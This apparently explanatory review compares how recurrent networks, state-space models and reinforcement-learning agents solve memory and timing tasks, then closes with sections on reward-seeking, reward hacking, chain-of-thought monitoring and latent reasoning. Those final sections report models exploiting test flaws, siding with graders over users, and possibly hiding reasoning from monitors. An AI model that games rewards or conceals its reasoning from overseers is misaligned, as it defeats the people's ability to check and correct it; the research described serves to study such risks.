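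A plain recurrent network and a state-space model had to remember two angles in order and reproduce them after a variable delay. Each angle is a point on a circle, so the possible pairs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The recurrent network's representation of this torus kept nearly the same geometry throughout the delay, while the state-space model's changed. This may be because a state-space model's linear update can't create an attractor in the shape of a ring or torus, so the model may have to store the angles in a pattern that keeps changing.

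The next comparison covered recurrent networks and state-space models, both trained and untrained. By RSA, a common measure of geometry based on which inputs produce similar hidden states, the trained recurrent network was as similar to the untrained state-space models as to the trained ones. By DSA, untrained recurrent networks were the most similar to trained state-space models. MSA distinguished the two architectures from each other and trained networks from untrained ones, and it grouped networks of the same kind that had started from different random weights. The difference it measured between the architectures was therefore larger than the variation within each one.

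This shows that MSA responds to architecture and training. It's less clear that MSA tracks the algorithm a network uses, because nobody had independently established which of these networks used the same one. MSA also requires access to the network itself and a good description of how the inputs can vary, which is easy to give for two angles but hard for the images an agent sees in a game.

### What makes networks more or less alike

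Huang and colleagues used their three measures on 3,400 recurrent networks. They trained 50 networks for each condition and stopped each one soon after it reached a fixed error, so that the networks in a condition performed about equally well. There were four tasks:

- the flip-flop task
- delayed discrimination, in which the network sees two pulses separated by a delay and reports which was larger
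- generating sine waves
- path integration, in which the network tracks its position from its direction and speed.

DSA scores can be compared only within a task, because their scale depends on the analysis settings. To estimate the noise floor, the team split each network's recorded activity in two and compared the halves. The distances between networks were on average about ten times larger than those between halves, so the networks really did differ.

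The team then varied four factors. They made tasks more complex, mainly by adding input and output channels for the network to handle at once. They changed the strength of feature learning, which is how much a network reshapes its internal features during training instead of relying on the random ones it starts with. They varied the number of units while trying to hold feature learning constant, because wider networks otherwise tend to rely more on their random features. Finally, they added penalties that simplified the recurrent weights by pushing many of them to zero or concentrating them in a few patterns. The table shows how each change affected the spread between networks.

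| Increase in | Dynamics | Weights | Errors on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | less spread | more spread | less spread |
| Feature learning | less spread | more spread | more spread |
| Network size | less spread | less spread | less spread |
| Penalties on the weights | less spread | less spread | less spread |

The effects on dynamics and weights also held when networks learned to predict a chaotic system, and the effects of task complexity on both held in GRUs that generated sine waves. None of the factors had a uniform effect on geometry, which the team measured by comparing hidden states with SVCCA.

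Feature learning made the networks' dynamics more alike but their errors on longer trials more varied, so networks with similar dynamics in training can still behave differently on trials of other lengths. The average error on the longer trials also rose in three of the four tasks, so the networks may have overfitted to the trial length used in training.

The effect of network size on weights is harder to interpret. To compare networks of different sizes, Huang and colleagues divided the weight distance by the number of weights. For two unrelated random matrices with n units and weights of typical size s, this gives roughly

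√2 · s · n / n² = √2 · s / n

In these experiments, s at the start of training grew in proportion to √n, so the measured difference shrinks as 1/√n. Going from 64 to 256 units would halve it even for untrained networks with nothing in common. Some of the apparent agreement between large networks may therefore come from how the difference is calculated.

### Why harder tasks have opposite effects on dynamics and weights

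The first row of the table describes a test of the contravariance principle, which Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed in 2024. The principle is that the harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has, so networks that solve it are more likely to resemble one another. Cao and Yamins wanted to explain why artificial networks often resemble the brain when both do the same task.

The flip-flop task shows how this could work for dynamics. A one-bit version needs two stable states, and the network's activity can otherwise take almost any form. A three-bit version needs eight, and each input has to move the state from any of them to the right neighbour. The task therefore determines more of the hidden state's movement, which leaves less room for networks to differ.

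Huang and colleagues found the same effect when they made delayed discrimination harder in other ways. The dynamics became more alike when they lengthened the delay, and when they required the network to report how much the pulses differed as well as which was larger. The second change also added line attractors to the network, which makes sense because it now had to keep track of a quantity.

The weights diverge more on harder tasks because the networks have to change more to solve them. For an easy task, the random features a network starts with may be nearly enough, so its weights stay close to their initial values. On a harder task the weights move further, and networks with different starting points move in different directions. Suppose two networks start 10 units apart and each moves a distance r in an unrelated direction. In a space with thousands of weights, such directions are nearly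 at right angles, so the final distance is about √(10² + 2r²), which is 12.2 if r is 5 and 17.3 if r is 10.

The measurements fit this explanation. Weights moved further from their starting values on more complex tasks, and when the team strengthened feature learning directly, the dynamics again became more alike and the weights less alike. But the weight distance also grows when the weights simply get larger. Dividing it by the size of the weights would show how much of the increase comes from a real difference in their pattern. The DSA result needs a similar check, because the noise floor was also lower for the hardest version of each task than for the easiest.

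In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) turn the principle into theorems, mainly about feedforward networks. They measure a task's difficulty by the minimum number of units in a layer that any network must use to solve it. Suppose two networks' activity matches, up to a linear transformation, in two neighbouring layers. If the first of those layers has 100 units and the task requires at least 80, at least 80 of them must match individually. They also prove that, in networks without redundant units, a match at the last layer almost always extends back through the earlier ones. It is still unknown whether trained networks come close to having no redundant units.

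To explain the result of Huang and colleagues, they also suggest that a hard task fixes the computation, but that many sets of weights can carry it out because we can reorder units, rescale them or add redundant ones. Redundant units could explain the result, but reordering can't, because the weight distance already allows for it.

The principle may also depend on what makes a task hard. Adding channels to a flip-flop task repeats the same problem, which adds constraints but no new strategies. Turner and colleagues point out that a more complex task could instead allow more algorithms. Huang and colleagues leave tasks like Ready-Set-Go, which have several distinct kinds of solution, to future work.

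### What remains untested for agents

All these networks learned by supervision, and their outputs had no effect on their inputs. Even in path integration, the network received its movements rather than choosing them. Agents gather their own training data, so two copies with different starting weights could learn solutions that differ more than those of supervised networks do. Reinforcement learning may also tend to produce different solutions than supervised learning does.

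We also don't know whether harder tasks make agents more alike. The range of solutions an agent can use depends on its environment as well as on what the task requires. For example, if we make the positions in a uniform room look different, the timing requirement stays the same, but an agent can now also keep time by moving.

These measures need care when applied to agents. The feedforward agent of 2019 had no hidden state and kept time through the movement of its gaze on the screen, so comparing its network activity with an LSTM's would not be enough. Even two recurrent agents may receive different inputs because they act differently, and the same network can settle into a cycle under one input and at a fixed point under another. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues point out that DSA ignores how inputs affect the dynamics. *InputDSA* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) describes a version that separates the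 effect of the inputs from the network's own dynamics, and names reinforcement learning agents as one use for it.

Studies of agents have usually examined far fewer networks. Singh and colleagues analysed five of their plume-tracking agents, and one lacked a structure that the other four had. Deverett and colleagues found the gaze path in several separately trained feedforward agents. But a few runs can easily miss a rarer solution. If a solution turns up in one run in twenty, there is a 77 per cent chance that it will appear in none of five runs, and 59 runs are needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

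## How training conditions select among solutions

Two networks with the same architecture can learn different solutions to the same task if their training conditions differ. Researchers can change the learning method, penalize large weights or high activity, add noise, or vary the tasks. Even technical settings can matter. In the 2019 timing study, 10-step updates severely impaired the feedforward agent but barely affected the LSTM.

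### Learning from rewards or from correct answers

Most of the studies that compare solutions across many networks used supervised learning, whereas agents usually learn from rewards. *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning* (Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on the same plain recurrent network of 250 units. In the main task, the network receives two noisy stimuli and a cue showing which one is relevant. Each stimulus favours one of two answers, strongly or weakly. After a delay, the network must give the answer that the relevant stimulus favoured.

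One set of networks learned by reinforcement with PPO. The other learned from the correct output at every step, which was "keep waiting" until the end of the trial and then the right choice. Training stopped once a network reached 95 per cent accuracy, so the two sets performed about equally well.

To find the attractors, Kononov and colleagues left the stimulus on for longer than in a normal trial and watched where the hidden state settled. Their networks use ReLU units, so while the same units stay active, the update is linear:

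h′ = Wh + s

Here h and W cover only the active units, and s is the constant input from the stimulus. Suppose the hidden state is slightly away from a fixed point, and each step rotates this deviation by 30 degrees. If each step also multiplies its length by 0.9, 28 per cent of the deviation remains after 12 steps, and the state settles. If each step multiplies it by 1.1, the deviation more than triples in that time and keeps growing until some units switch on or off, which changes W. The state can then keep oscillating without ever repeating exactly, which Kononov and colleagues call a quasi-periodic attractor.

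While the stimulus was on, the supervised networks nearly always settled at a fixed point. The reinforcement-trained networks often oscillated, especially when the stimulus was weak, and then held their final decision at one of two stable fixed points. The reinforcement-trained networks also had about equal numbers of units responding to evidence for each answer, while the supervised networks often had unequal numbers.

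Kononov and colleagues think the oscillations help the network combine ambiguous evidence, but they leave testing whether disrupting the oscillations makes decisions worse to future work. The attractors also describe what happens during an unusually long stimulus, and a normal trial may end before an oscillation develops.

Another possible explanation is the initial weights. When Kononov and colleagues drew the weights from a wider range, oscillations became much more common after reinforcement learning but hardly changed after supervised learning. Large random weights can make a network oscillate before any training. If PPO changes the recurrent weights less than supervised learning does on the way to 95 per cent accuracy, some of these initial oscillations may remain. Measuring how far the weights moved under each method would help to settle this.

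### Evolution and reinforcement learning

The learning method can matter even for an agent without memory. *Evolutionary Learning Outperforms Reinforcement Learning on Non-Markovian Tasks*, an older paper by de Croon, van Dartel and Postma, compares the two methods on an agent that moves along the bottom of a grid 20 columns wide while an object falls towards it, drifting sideways. The agent must catch objects two columns wide and avoid objects four columns wide. Its four sensors detect whether the object is directly above them, but many readings fit either size. The controller is a table that assigns each reading one move of up to ten columns left or right.

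Evolutionary search and three reinforcement learning methods all filled in the same kind of table, with the same number of trials. The baseline was random search, which tries 5,000 random tables and keeps the best. De Croon and colleagues also switched off some sensors to make the readings more ambiguous. The results table shows the average percentage of objects the agent handled correctly, where chance is 50%.

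| Sensors | Evolution | Random search | Best reinforcement learning method |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four working | 85.2 | 77.9 | 80.6 |
| One at the end off | 80.4 | 75.8 | 74.6 |
| Every second one off | 76.6 | 75.5 | 71.2 |
| Only one at the end working | 60.9 | 61.3 | 58.5 |

Evolution beat reinforcement learning in every case, and even random search beat it when readings were ambiguous. De Croon and colleagues explain this by how each method evaluates actions. Their reinforcement learners estimate a value for each action at each reading and choose the action with the highest value, while evolution scores whole tables. A made-up example with two readings shows the problem. The entries are success rates in per cent.

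| | Stay at second reading | Jump at second reading |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at first reading | 60 | 60 |
| Jump at first reading | 20 | 90 |

At the first reading, staying succeeds 60 per cent of the time on average and jumping 55 per cent. At the second, jumping has the higher average. Choosing the action with the higher average at each reading gives "stay, then jump", which scores 60, although jumping both times scores 90.

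With every second sensor off, there are only 194,481 possible tables, so de Croon and colleagues tested them all. Every action had an average success rate between 43 and 53 per cent. The table built from the actions with the highest averages scored 51.25 per cent, while the best table scored 77.5. All the best tables moved the agent six columns when the sensors detected nothing. Evolution produced this move more often than the simplest reinforcement learner, which tended to learn to stay still or move two columns.

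This can't be the whole explanation, because that learner averaged 67.2 per cent on this version, well above 51.25. A learner keeps updating its values as its other choices change, so in the made-up example, jumping at the first reading starts to look better once the learner usually jumps at the second. PPO and similar methods adjust the policy directly instead of picking the action with the highest value, so they may not share this weakness. Li and colleagues, for example, found closed loops in the hidden states of recurrent controllers trained with either PPO or evolution.

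The length of training can also affect which solution an agent learns. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) predicts that deep reinforcement learning starts with simple policies that fall far short of the best possible return, then moves to more complex policies that come closer. In a grid world, the shortfall in return dropped in sudden steps while a measure of the policy's complexity rose. Two identical agents that stop training at different times may therefore have different kinds of policy.

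### Small weights favour a persistent memory

Huang and colleagues found that penalties on the weights make networks more alike, but did not determine which solution a penalty favours. *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) works this out for a very simple task. The network receives a number as a brief pulse and must output the same number after a delay τ. Its output at any other time doesn't matter.

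The network is linear, and its hidden state x changes continuously:

dx/dt = −x + Wx + b · input, output = c · x

The input weights b write the number into the hidden state, and the readout weights c read it out. Without W, activity would fall to 1/e, or 37 per cent, of its value in one unit of time. Among all the networks that give the right output, Qian and Pehlevan look for the one that minimises

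total activity + λ × (sum of the squared weights in W and b)

Total activity is the squared length of x, summed over time. The setting λ determines how heavily weights are penalized relative to activity. The length of the readout c is fixed at 1, because otherwise a network could have almost no activity and multiply it by a very large readout.

Suppose first that λ is large, so only the weights matter, and consider a network with a single unit that feeds back to itself with weight α. Its activity decays at the rate 1 − α, so the input weight has to be e^((1−α)τ) for the right number to remain at the end. The cost of the weights is then

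α² + e^(2(1−α)τ)

With a delay of 5, this is about 22,000 when α is 0, 149 when α is 0.5, and 3.5 when α is 0.9. It approaches 2 as α approaches 1, because a little feedback adds far less to the weight cost than an input large enough to outlast the decay. For any delay of at least one time unit, Qian and Pehlevan prove that no stable network of any size has a weight cost below 2. The best solution is therefore a single persistent mode, a pattern of activity that hardly fades and works almost like a line attractor.

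Even without an explicit penalty, ordinary gradient descent leads to the same solution if the weights start small and W stays stable. This may be part of why researchers so often find persistent states in trained networks.

### Low activity favours an amplifying chain

The persistent mode uses a lot of activity because the signal stays near full strength throughout the delay and long afterwards. The least active single-unit network has a total activity of eτ, or 13.6 for a delay of τ = 5.

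If λ is close to zero, so that only activity matters, the network can do much better by staying almost inactive until it must produce its output. It can do this with a chain of N units in which each unit drives the next and the last one provides the output. Each unit decays at rate N/τ, so a signal takes about τ to pass along the chain. If the signal grows tenfold at every link, it can start tiny and reach full size only at the end. Longer chains have faster units, so the final burst can be shorter.

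With strong amplification and the best input weights, the total activity is about πτ/N. For N = 100 units and a delay of τ = 5, that is 0.16 instead of 13.6. No linear network with 100 units can get below τ/N, which is 0.05 here. But the squared weights of this chain add up to more than 76,000, compared with about 2 for the persistent mode.

Between these extremes, the cost of a chain with m units is roughly

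τ/m + λm³/τ²

ignoring constant factors. The first term is the activity and the second is the weights. The best length is proportional to λ^(−1/4) τ^(3/4), so weights have to become 10,000 times cheaper before the best chain is ten times longer. These exponents apply only to simple chains. When Qian and Pehlevan let a computer search for the best network at each λ, it found chains with some feedback between the units, and these also involved more units as weights became cheaper.

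### Why the chain is fragile

A chain that amplifies a small signal also amplifies small errors. Let s(t) be the list of how much a small push to each unit at time t would change the final output. If the number to remember is 1, then at every moment of the delay

s(t) · x(t) = 1

because the final output depends entirely on the current activity. When the activity has a length of only 0.01, the sensitivity s must therefore have a length of at least 100. Adding this up over the delay gives

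total activity × total squared sensitivity ≥ τ²

If random noise disturbs every unit, the variance of the output error is proportional to the total squared sensitivity. By the inequality, this total is at least 159 for the chain of 100 units, compared with 5 for a perfectly persistent memory. The chain's actual total is far higher because it grows exponentially with the number of units.

Qian and Pehlevan then added a penalty on sensitivity. The best networks now stayed moderately active during the delay instead of falling silent, and stronger penalties led to higher activity.

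The most active directions of the hidden state also differ from those that control the output. If each link in the chain amplifies activity tenfold, a unit two links before the end is roughly a hundred times less active than the last one, but a push of the same size there can have a hundred times the effect. Principal component analysis ranks directions by how much they vary, so it would pick out the end of the chain, and the earlier units would look like noise. In the optimised networks, the activity looked low-dimensional even when the weights used many dimensions.

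This matters for studies that rely on principal components, such as the one by Deverett and colleagues. Nothing suggests that their LSTM used an amplifying chain, but the component that looked like a counter may not be what triggers the response, even though it varies strongly.

The same trade-off appeared in nonlinear networks, which had to remember +1 or −1 and report it during a short window. When training penalized large weights heavily, the networks stored the two values at two stable fixed points. When the penalty was weak enough, the fixed points disappeared, and the activity followed a timed path that peaked in the response window. These networks were less active and, again, more sensitive to noise.

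A timed burst only works if the delay before the answer is predictable. If the delay varied unpredictably, a network that was right after five time units would often be wrong after six, much like controller B in MemoryChain. The analysis assumes a fixed delay, so it probably overstates how good a solution the chain would be in a less predictable task.

Real brains may use something in between. Qian and Pehlevan trained networks to reproduce a simple summary of activity from the motor cortex of mice, which had to remember whether to respond left or right. Training covered each trial only until just after the signal to respond, leaving the rest to test the networks' predictions. The predicted signal faded too fast if activity was penalized too heavily, and didn't fade at all if weights were. Networks trained with an intermediate penalty and some noise matched the recordings best. As in the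 mice, pushing the networks' activity in directions with little activity could reverse the choice.

### Penalising the usual solution

Costs and noise favour a particular kind of solution. One can also ask for any solution that differs from the usual one, as Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, do with a method called Iterative Neural Similarity Deflation:

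1. Train a reference network in the normal way.
2. Train a second network on the same task, with a penalty if its activity can predict the reference network's activity.
3. Train a third network with a penalty for similarity to either of the first two, and so on.

The similarity is the share of the reference network's activity that the best linear prediction from the new network accounts for:

S = 1 − (squared prediction error)/(squared reference activity)

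Before comparing two networks, the method removes the part of their activity that determines the output, since all networks that solve the task must share this part. The penalty applies to predicting the reference network from the new one. If it applied to the reverse prediction, the new network could avoid the penalty by keeping the old solution in a few units and filling the rest with irrelevant activity.

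MemoryChain roughly illustrates what S measures, if we skip the step of removing the output. Controller C's hidden state is always the opposite of A's, so multiplying it by −1 predicts A perfectly, and S is 1. Controller B's state keeps changing sign while A's stays the same. Over the cue and four blanks, the best prediction multiplies B's state by 1/5, and S is only 0.04. The method favors different solutions, whether better or worse, so the penalty would reject C and accept B, even though B is the one that fails when the delay gets longer.

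Qian and Pehlevan tried it on three tasks. For each task, they also trained 40 standard networks, which consistently learned the usual solution.

| Task | Usual solution | First alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Add up one of two noisy inputs, depending on a cue | two line attractors | oscillations whose shape depends on the cue |
| Three-bit flip-flop | eight stable fixed points | oscillations around unstable fixed points |
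| Remember an angle | a ring of persistent states | a rotating pattern that keeps the angles in order |

In the adding task, DSA also showed a much larger difference between the alternatives and the standard networks than among the standard networks themselves.

The first task resembles the one in which Kononov and colleagues found oscillations after reinforcement learning. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different kinds of units, but it suggests that a recurrent network trained with supervision can also solve such a task by oscillating, and that ordinary supervised training rarely produces this solution.

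Under the conditions used in training, the standard networks usually did better. Results were mixed on the out-of-distribution tests, which used more noise, longer trials or longer memory periods. With a lot of noise, the second alternative did somewhat better than the standard networks on the adding and flip-flop tasks. On the angle task, the first alternative did clearly better when both the noise and the demand on memory were high, but clearly worse when the demand on memory was low. The second alternative never beat the standard networks on that task.

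These results show that the alternatives behave differently. They are weaker evidence that oscillating makes a network more robust, because Qian and Pehlevan compared only one network from each round of the method with the 40 standard ones, and neither alternative did better on all three tasks. Qian and Pehlevan also haven't tried the method on timing tasks, where Turner and colleagues found that ordinary training already produces several kinds of solution.

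### Varied training

Varied training can rule out some solutions. If MemoryChain used delays of both four and five blanks in training, controller B would no longer earn full reward. Variety may also influence which of several successful solutions an agent learns, because it changes how much the agent practices each one.

Suppose an agent trains for 1,000 updates and can learn two strategies, a local trick that works in only one environment and a general strategy that works in all of them. At the start, the trick is a hundredth as common as the agent's ordinary behaviour, and the general strategy is a millionth as common. Each update in which a strategy succeeds raises its frequency relative to ordinary behaviour by 4 per cent for the trick and 2 per cent for the general strategy.

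With a single environment, both strategies get all 1,000 updates, and the trick wins easily. With ten environments, the trick gets only 100 updates and ends up about half as common as ordinary behaviour:

0.01 × 1.04¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.5

The general strategy still gets all 1,000 and ends up about 400 times as common:

0.000001 × 1.02¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 400

So the general strategy can win even though it starts out much rarer and gains less from each update.

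Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that describes the pressures that make a trait of an AI model more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments.

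One such strategy is reward-seeking, which Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, defines as reasoning about what would lead to a high reward and then acting on it. Meinke, who also worked on the framework, distinguishes it from reward hacking, which means earning a high reward through actions that the designers didn't intend. An agent in a boat-racing game that drove in circles to collect points was reward hacking but not reward-seeking, because it had no concept of its reward. A model can also seek reward without reward hacking, for example if it solves a programming task honestly only because it expects the grader to catch any cheating.

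Reward-seeking could spread in varied training because asking "what will the grader reward?" can help in any environment with a grader, whereas a trick for passing one set of tests helps only there. *Physics of RL* reaches the same conclusion with a separate toy model, in which the rarer reward-seeking is before training, the more varied the training has to be for it to take over. Plotted against the starting probability on logarithmic scales, the variety required in the model is roughly a straight line, so each tenfold drop in that probability multiplies the required variety by about the same factor.

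These predictions come from mathematical models. Apollo Research reports that experiments with several training set-ups and models confirmed the decomposition itself. This supports Apollo's account of how traits become more or less common, but doesn't settle whether greater variety makes real models seek reward.

Direct measurements of reward-seeking have given mixed results so far. Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a test that uses made-up documents to teach a model that its grader wants one thing and someone else, such as its users, wants another. The test then measures which of the two the model tries to please. Among versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning, later ones sided more with the grader. But vigji (2026) tried to replicate this with the open model Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and did not find the effect.

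Both experiments compared earlier and later stages of training, so they don't isolate the effect of variety. To isolate it, one could train copies of the same model with equal computing power, some on a few environments and others on many, and then give them all the same test.

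## Predicting and controlling an agent from how it solves its task

In MemoryChain, controllers A and B earn the same score in training, but adding a single blank separates them completely. We could have predicted this from their hidden states. Knowing how an agent solves its task helps us predict its behaviour whenever its conditions change. We also know what to alter when we want to change that behaviour.

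### Interfering with a clock

Simplified versions of the two clocks from the 2019 timing study are the internal counter and a gaze path that moves out and back at one step per frame. If the sample interval is 40 frames, an agent with either clock responds about 40 frames after Set. The table shows how many frames after Set we should expect each agent to respond if someone interferes during the trial.

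| Interference | Internal counter | Gaze path | Closest test so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset the hidden state at Set | no longer depends on the sample | 40 | maze agents |
| Lower the count by 10 just before Set | 30 | 40 | Sokoban agents |
| Return the gaze to the start of its path just before Set | 40 | 0 | an LSTM agent and rats |
| Move the gaze back 10 steps just before Set | 40 | 30 | none |
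| Hold the gaze still for the last 10 frames before Set | 40 | 30 | none |
| Hold the gaze still for 10 frames on the way back | 40 | 50 | none |

The small changes are more informative than the complete resets. After a reset, an agent may fail because it has lost the count, or because the network is in a state that never occurred in training. But if a small change makes the agent respond exactly 10 frames early, it is hard to see what could explain this other than a change in its count.

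The last row would also help answer whether the real LSTM agent timed the second half of the trial partly by gaze position, which is still an open question. If it did, holding its gaze still would make it late.

Deverett and colleagues report none of these tests, but other researchers have run similar ones on different tasks. When Li and colleagues randomised the route information in the hidden state of maze agents, the agents lost their head start. Bush and colleagues wrote plans into the hidden state of Sokoban agents, which usually followed them. Both results fit the predictions for an agent with internal memory.

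Evidence from an artificial agent and from rats supports the third row. The LSTM agent that Pednekar and colleagues trained still kept time on a blank video, as an agent with an internal clock should, whereas experienced rats did worse when Safaie and colleagues varied the treadmill's speed. Nobody seems to have blocked an artificial agent's movements during the interval. The closest test is one that a reviewer of the 2019 paper proposed, which would confine both agents' gaze until Set.

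You can't always tell from an agent's architecture which column it belongs in. A feedforward controller can only be in the second column, but a recurrent one could be in either or both. For example, the GRU that Pedamonti and colleagues trained with the whole maze in view relied on visible cues. To make such an agent forget something, an operator would have to clear its surroundings as well as its hidden state.

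### What the scores missed in ForageWorld

These predictions start from a good guess about the solution, which is harder to make in a richer task. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) studied agents in a survival game called ForageWorld. The world is a grid of 96 by 96 cells, and the agent sees only the 9 by 11 cells around it. It has to eat, drink, sleep and avoid predators. Food comes in patches that run out and slowly refill. Each time the agent dies, it starts in a new arena, so it has to find food again.

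The reward at each step is

0.1 × [1 + sign(health − 5) + sign(food − 5) + sign(drink − 5) + sign(energy − 5)]

where the sign is +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. An agent with all four levels above 5 receives 0.5. The paper describes the reward as positive only in that case, but the formula still gives 0.3 with one level below 5 and 0.1 with two. Either way, the agent earns nothing directly for exploring or for remembering where the food is.

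The main agent was a GRU with 512 units, trained with PPO. Performance dropped considerably when Simmons-Edler and colleagues replaced the GRU with a feedforward network. In a later article with the same title, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) add that agents without memory could not survive for long.

The reward curves showed that the GRU agents had learned to survive, but not how they survived. So the team analysed the agents' paths and hidden states with methods from research on animals. In a new arena, an agent first walked in loops from its starting point, each in a new direction. Once it had seen most of the arena, it travelled more or less directly between the food patches it had found. Foraging insects and rodents make a similar switch.

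The agents also went through a stage that was only partly visible in the reward curves. Early in training, they stayed near the starting point for long periods. After about 20,000 training iterations, they abruptly began to travel further, make tools more often and trade off food against water.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted a statistical model of how the agents chose among known patches, based on what had happened at each patch before. The agents preferred patches they had visited recently and patches where they had seen more cows, met fewer predators, and eaten less often. So if a predator appears at one of two otherwise similar patches, the agent will probably go to the other next time.

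Changing what the agent could see also changed how it explored, although its final score did not reflect this. Agents with only a forward view explored further early in training than agents that could see all around them, and often searched small areas more thoroughly.

**Position and planning.** Some of the agents were also trained to report their position relative to the starting point. From these agents' hidden states, a linear decoder could estimate their position up to 50 to 100 steps in the past or future. For agents trained without this objective, the decoder did no better than chance. Those agents also did worse in large arenas, but not in small ones. This makes sense if the agents navigate by keeping a running estimate of their position, since it is harder to get lost in a small arena.

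Simmons-Edler and colleagues interpret the forecasts of future position as implicit planning. The decoder shows only that future position is predictable from the hidden state, which is a weaker claim. If the hidden state encodes the agent's current position and heading, its future position is fairly predictable even if the agent chooses each step as it comes. In the Sokoban studies, researchers ran a stronger test by editing the plan. The 2026 article also emphasises that the agent had no training objective for planning, but the agent did have one for position, and the forecasts disappeared without that objective.

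Even after exploring the arena, the agents kept returning to the starting point from time to time. Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggest that this may help them reorient. Visiting a familiar place could correct the errors that build up in an agent's running estimate of its position. If so, the agent uses both its hidden state and its surroundings to track where it is, and preventing it from returning should make it slowly lose track of its position and have more trouble finding distant patches.

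### Do interpretability tools carry over between architectures?

The decoders and path analyses in ForageWorld work on any agent whose behaviour and internal activity we can record. Other tools are more closely tied to the networks that researchers first used them on. Sparse autoencoders, a popular example, were mostly developed on transformers. A network's activity at one layer is a list of hundreds of numbers, most of which help represent many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite this list as a combination of a few entries from a much larger dictionary. Ideally, each entry, called a feature, stands for one recognisable thing in the text, such as a date.

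Nagaraj, Joshi and Kunder (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, applied the method to two small language models, the state-space model Mamba-130m and the transformer Pythia-70m. They ran both on 10 million tokens (words or parts of words) of Wikipedia and recorded where each feature was active. For each of Mamba's 12,288 features, they found the Pythia feature with the greatest overlap:

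overlap = (tokens where both are active) / (tokens where at least one is active)

They counted features as aligned if their overlap was above 0.35, and 99.98 per cent of features met that threshold. They conclude from this that the architecture may have little effect on which concepts a model learns.

The overlaps don't support such a strong conclusion. The highest was only 0.41. If two features are each active on 100 tokens, an overlap of 0.41 means they share 58 tokens, and 0.35 means they share 52. Nagaraj and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose the 0.35 cut-off after looking at the data, and they didn't compare the overlaps with those of random pairs of features.

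Such a comparison matters because overlap by chance depends on how often features are active. For two unrelated features that are each active on a fraction p of tokens, the expected overlap is about

p / (2 − p)

The overlap expected by chance is 0.005 if p is 1 per cent, but 0.35 if p is 52 per cent. An overlap of 0.35 would therefore be far above chance for rare features but no better than chance for very common ones. All but three of the 12,288 values fall between 0.35 and 0.41, which is also odd. If the features were clean concepts, we would expect some pairs, such as features for a particular punctuation mark, to match almost perfectly.

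The differences Nagaraj and colleagues found between Mamba and Pythia are also hard to interpret. One Mamba feature responded to times in tables, slashes in web addresses and the hyphen in "K-12", whereas its closest match in Pythia responded only to line breaks after times in tables. They suggest that Mamba's fixed-size hidden state forces it to combine unrelated things. But Pythia's dictionary had 32,768 entries, nearly three times as many as Mamba's, and a smaller dictionary could have the same effect by itself.

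The tool therefore runs on both architectures and finds some features that people can describe. Here it analyzed the activity that passes between layers, which both architectures have. They differ most in the transformer's attention and Mamba's hidden state, which need separate study. As with parity, matching features could come from different algorithms. One model might detect that it is inside a table by looking back at the table's start, and the other by carrying a marker forward from that point.

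### Written reasoning as external memory

Where a language-model agent keeps its intermediate results matters because people can read some of those places. A transformer language model generates one token at a time, and each token passes through a fixed number of layers. Information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. The computation for a later token can use what the layers computed for earlier tokens, but a result from the last layer can reach the first layer again only if the model writes it out as tokens and then takes those tokens as input.

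Suppose a problem takes 1,000 steps, each needing the result of the one before, with no shortcut like those transformers use for parity. A model with 100 layers that completes one step per layer can do 100 steps before it writes anything. A longer prompt doesn't help, because all its tokens go through the same 100 layers in parallel. The model needs at least ten passes, so it has to write down an intermediate result at least nine times.

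This written working is called the chain of thought. It acts as external memory, like the bit that the load-unload cart sets and later reads, but the people overseeing the model can read it too. In the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and many other organisations argue that being able to read it is a valuable opportunity for safety. A second AI system can read the chain of thought and flag signs of planned misbehaviour. Models that exploited flaws in their tests have often written things like "Let's hack" there.

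Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model might reveal its reasoning. It can't finish hard enough tasks without writing its reasoning out, and it may do so on easier ones out of habit. The first reason is more dependable, but it applies only if causing serious harm requires long reasoning. They consider this likely for many of the worst risks but leave the general question open. Even on a hard task, a model might write out only the harmless part of its reasoning and do the rest internally.

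As with the gaze path, we can test whether the text works as memory by editing it. If we change an intermediate result in the chain of thought and the final answer changes to match, the model was using what it wrote. If the answer stays the same, the text may be closer to a commentary on a decision the model reached some other way.

### Models that loop internally

A model needs to write down intermediate results because it has a fixed number of layers, so a different architecture can remove that need. Suppose a model runs half of its 100 layers once and the other half 20 times before producing each token. Its computation is then 50 + 50 × 20 = 1,050 layers deep, enough to finish the 1,000-step problem without writing any intermediate results. Researchers call this latent reasoning. Korbak and colleagues warn that such models might not need to put any of their thoughts into words.

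The question became practical in September 2026, when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique in OpenAI's forthcoming model Astra improved the model's performance but would make it reveal less of its thinking. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, the article likened the technique to a 2025 design by Geiping and colleagues that repeats layers in this way.

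Several safety researchers were alarmed. *OpenAI新模型陷入失控争议，首席科学家回应* (吕, 2026) reports that Buck Shlegeris of the safety organisation Redwood Research wasn't sure that Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models, but thought that many more loops would make its written reasoning useless for monitoring. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of computation in the leading models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He agreed that monitoring the chain of thought was getting harder, but said that changes in architecture were not the cause.

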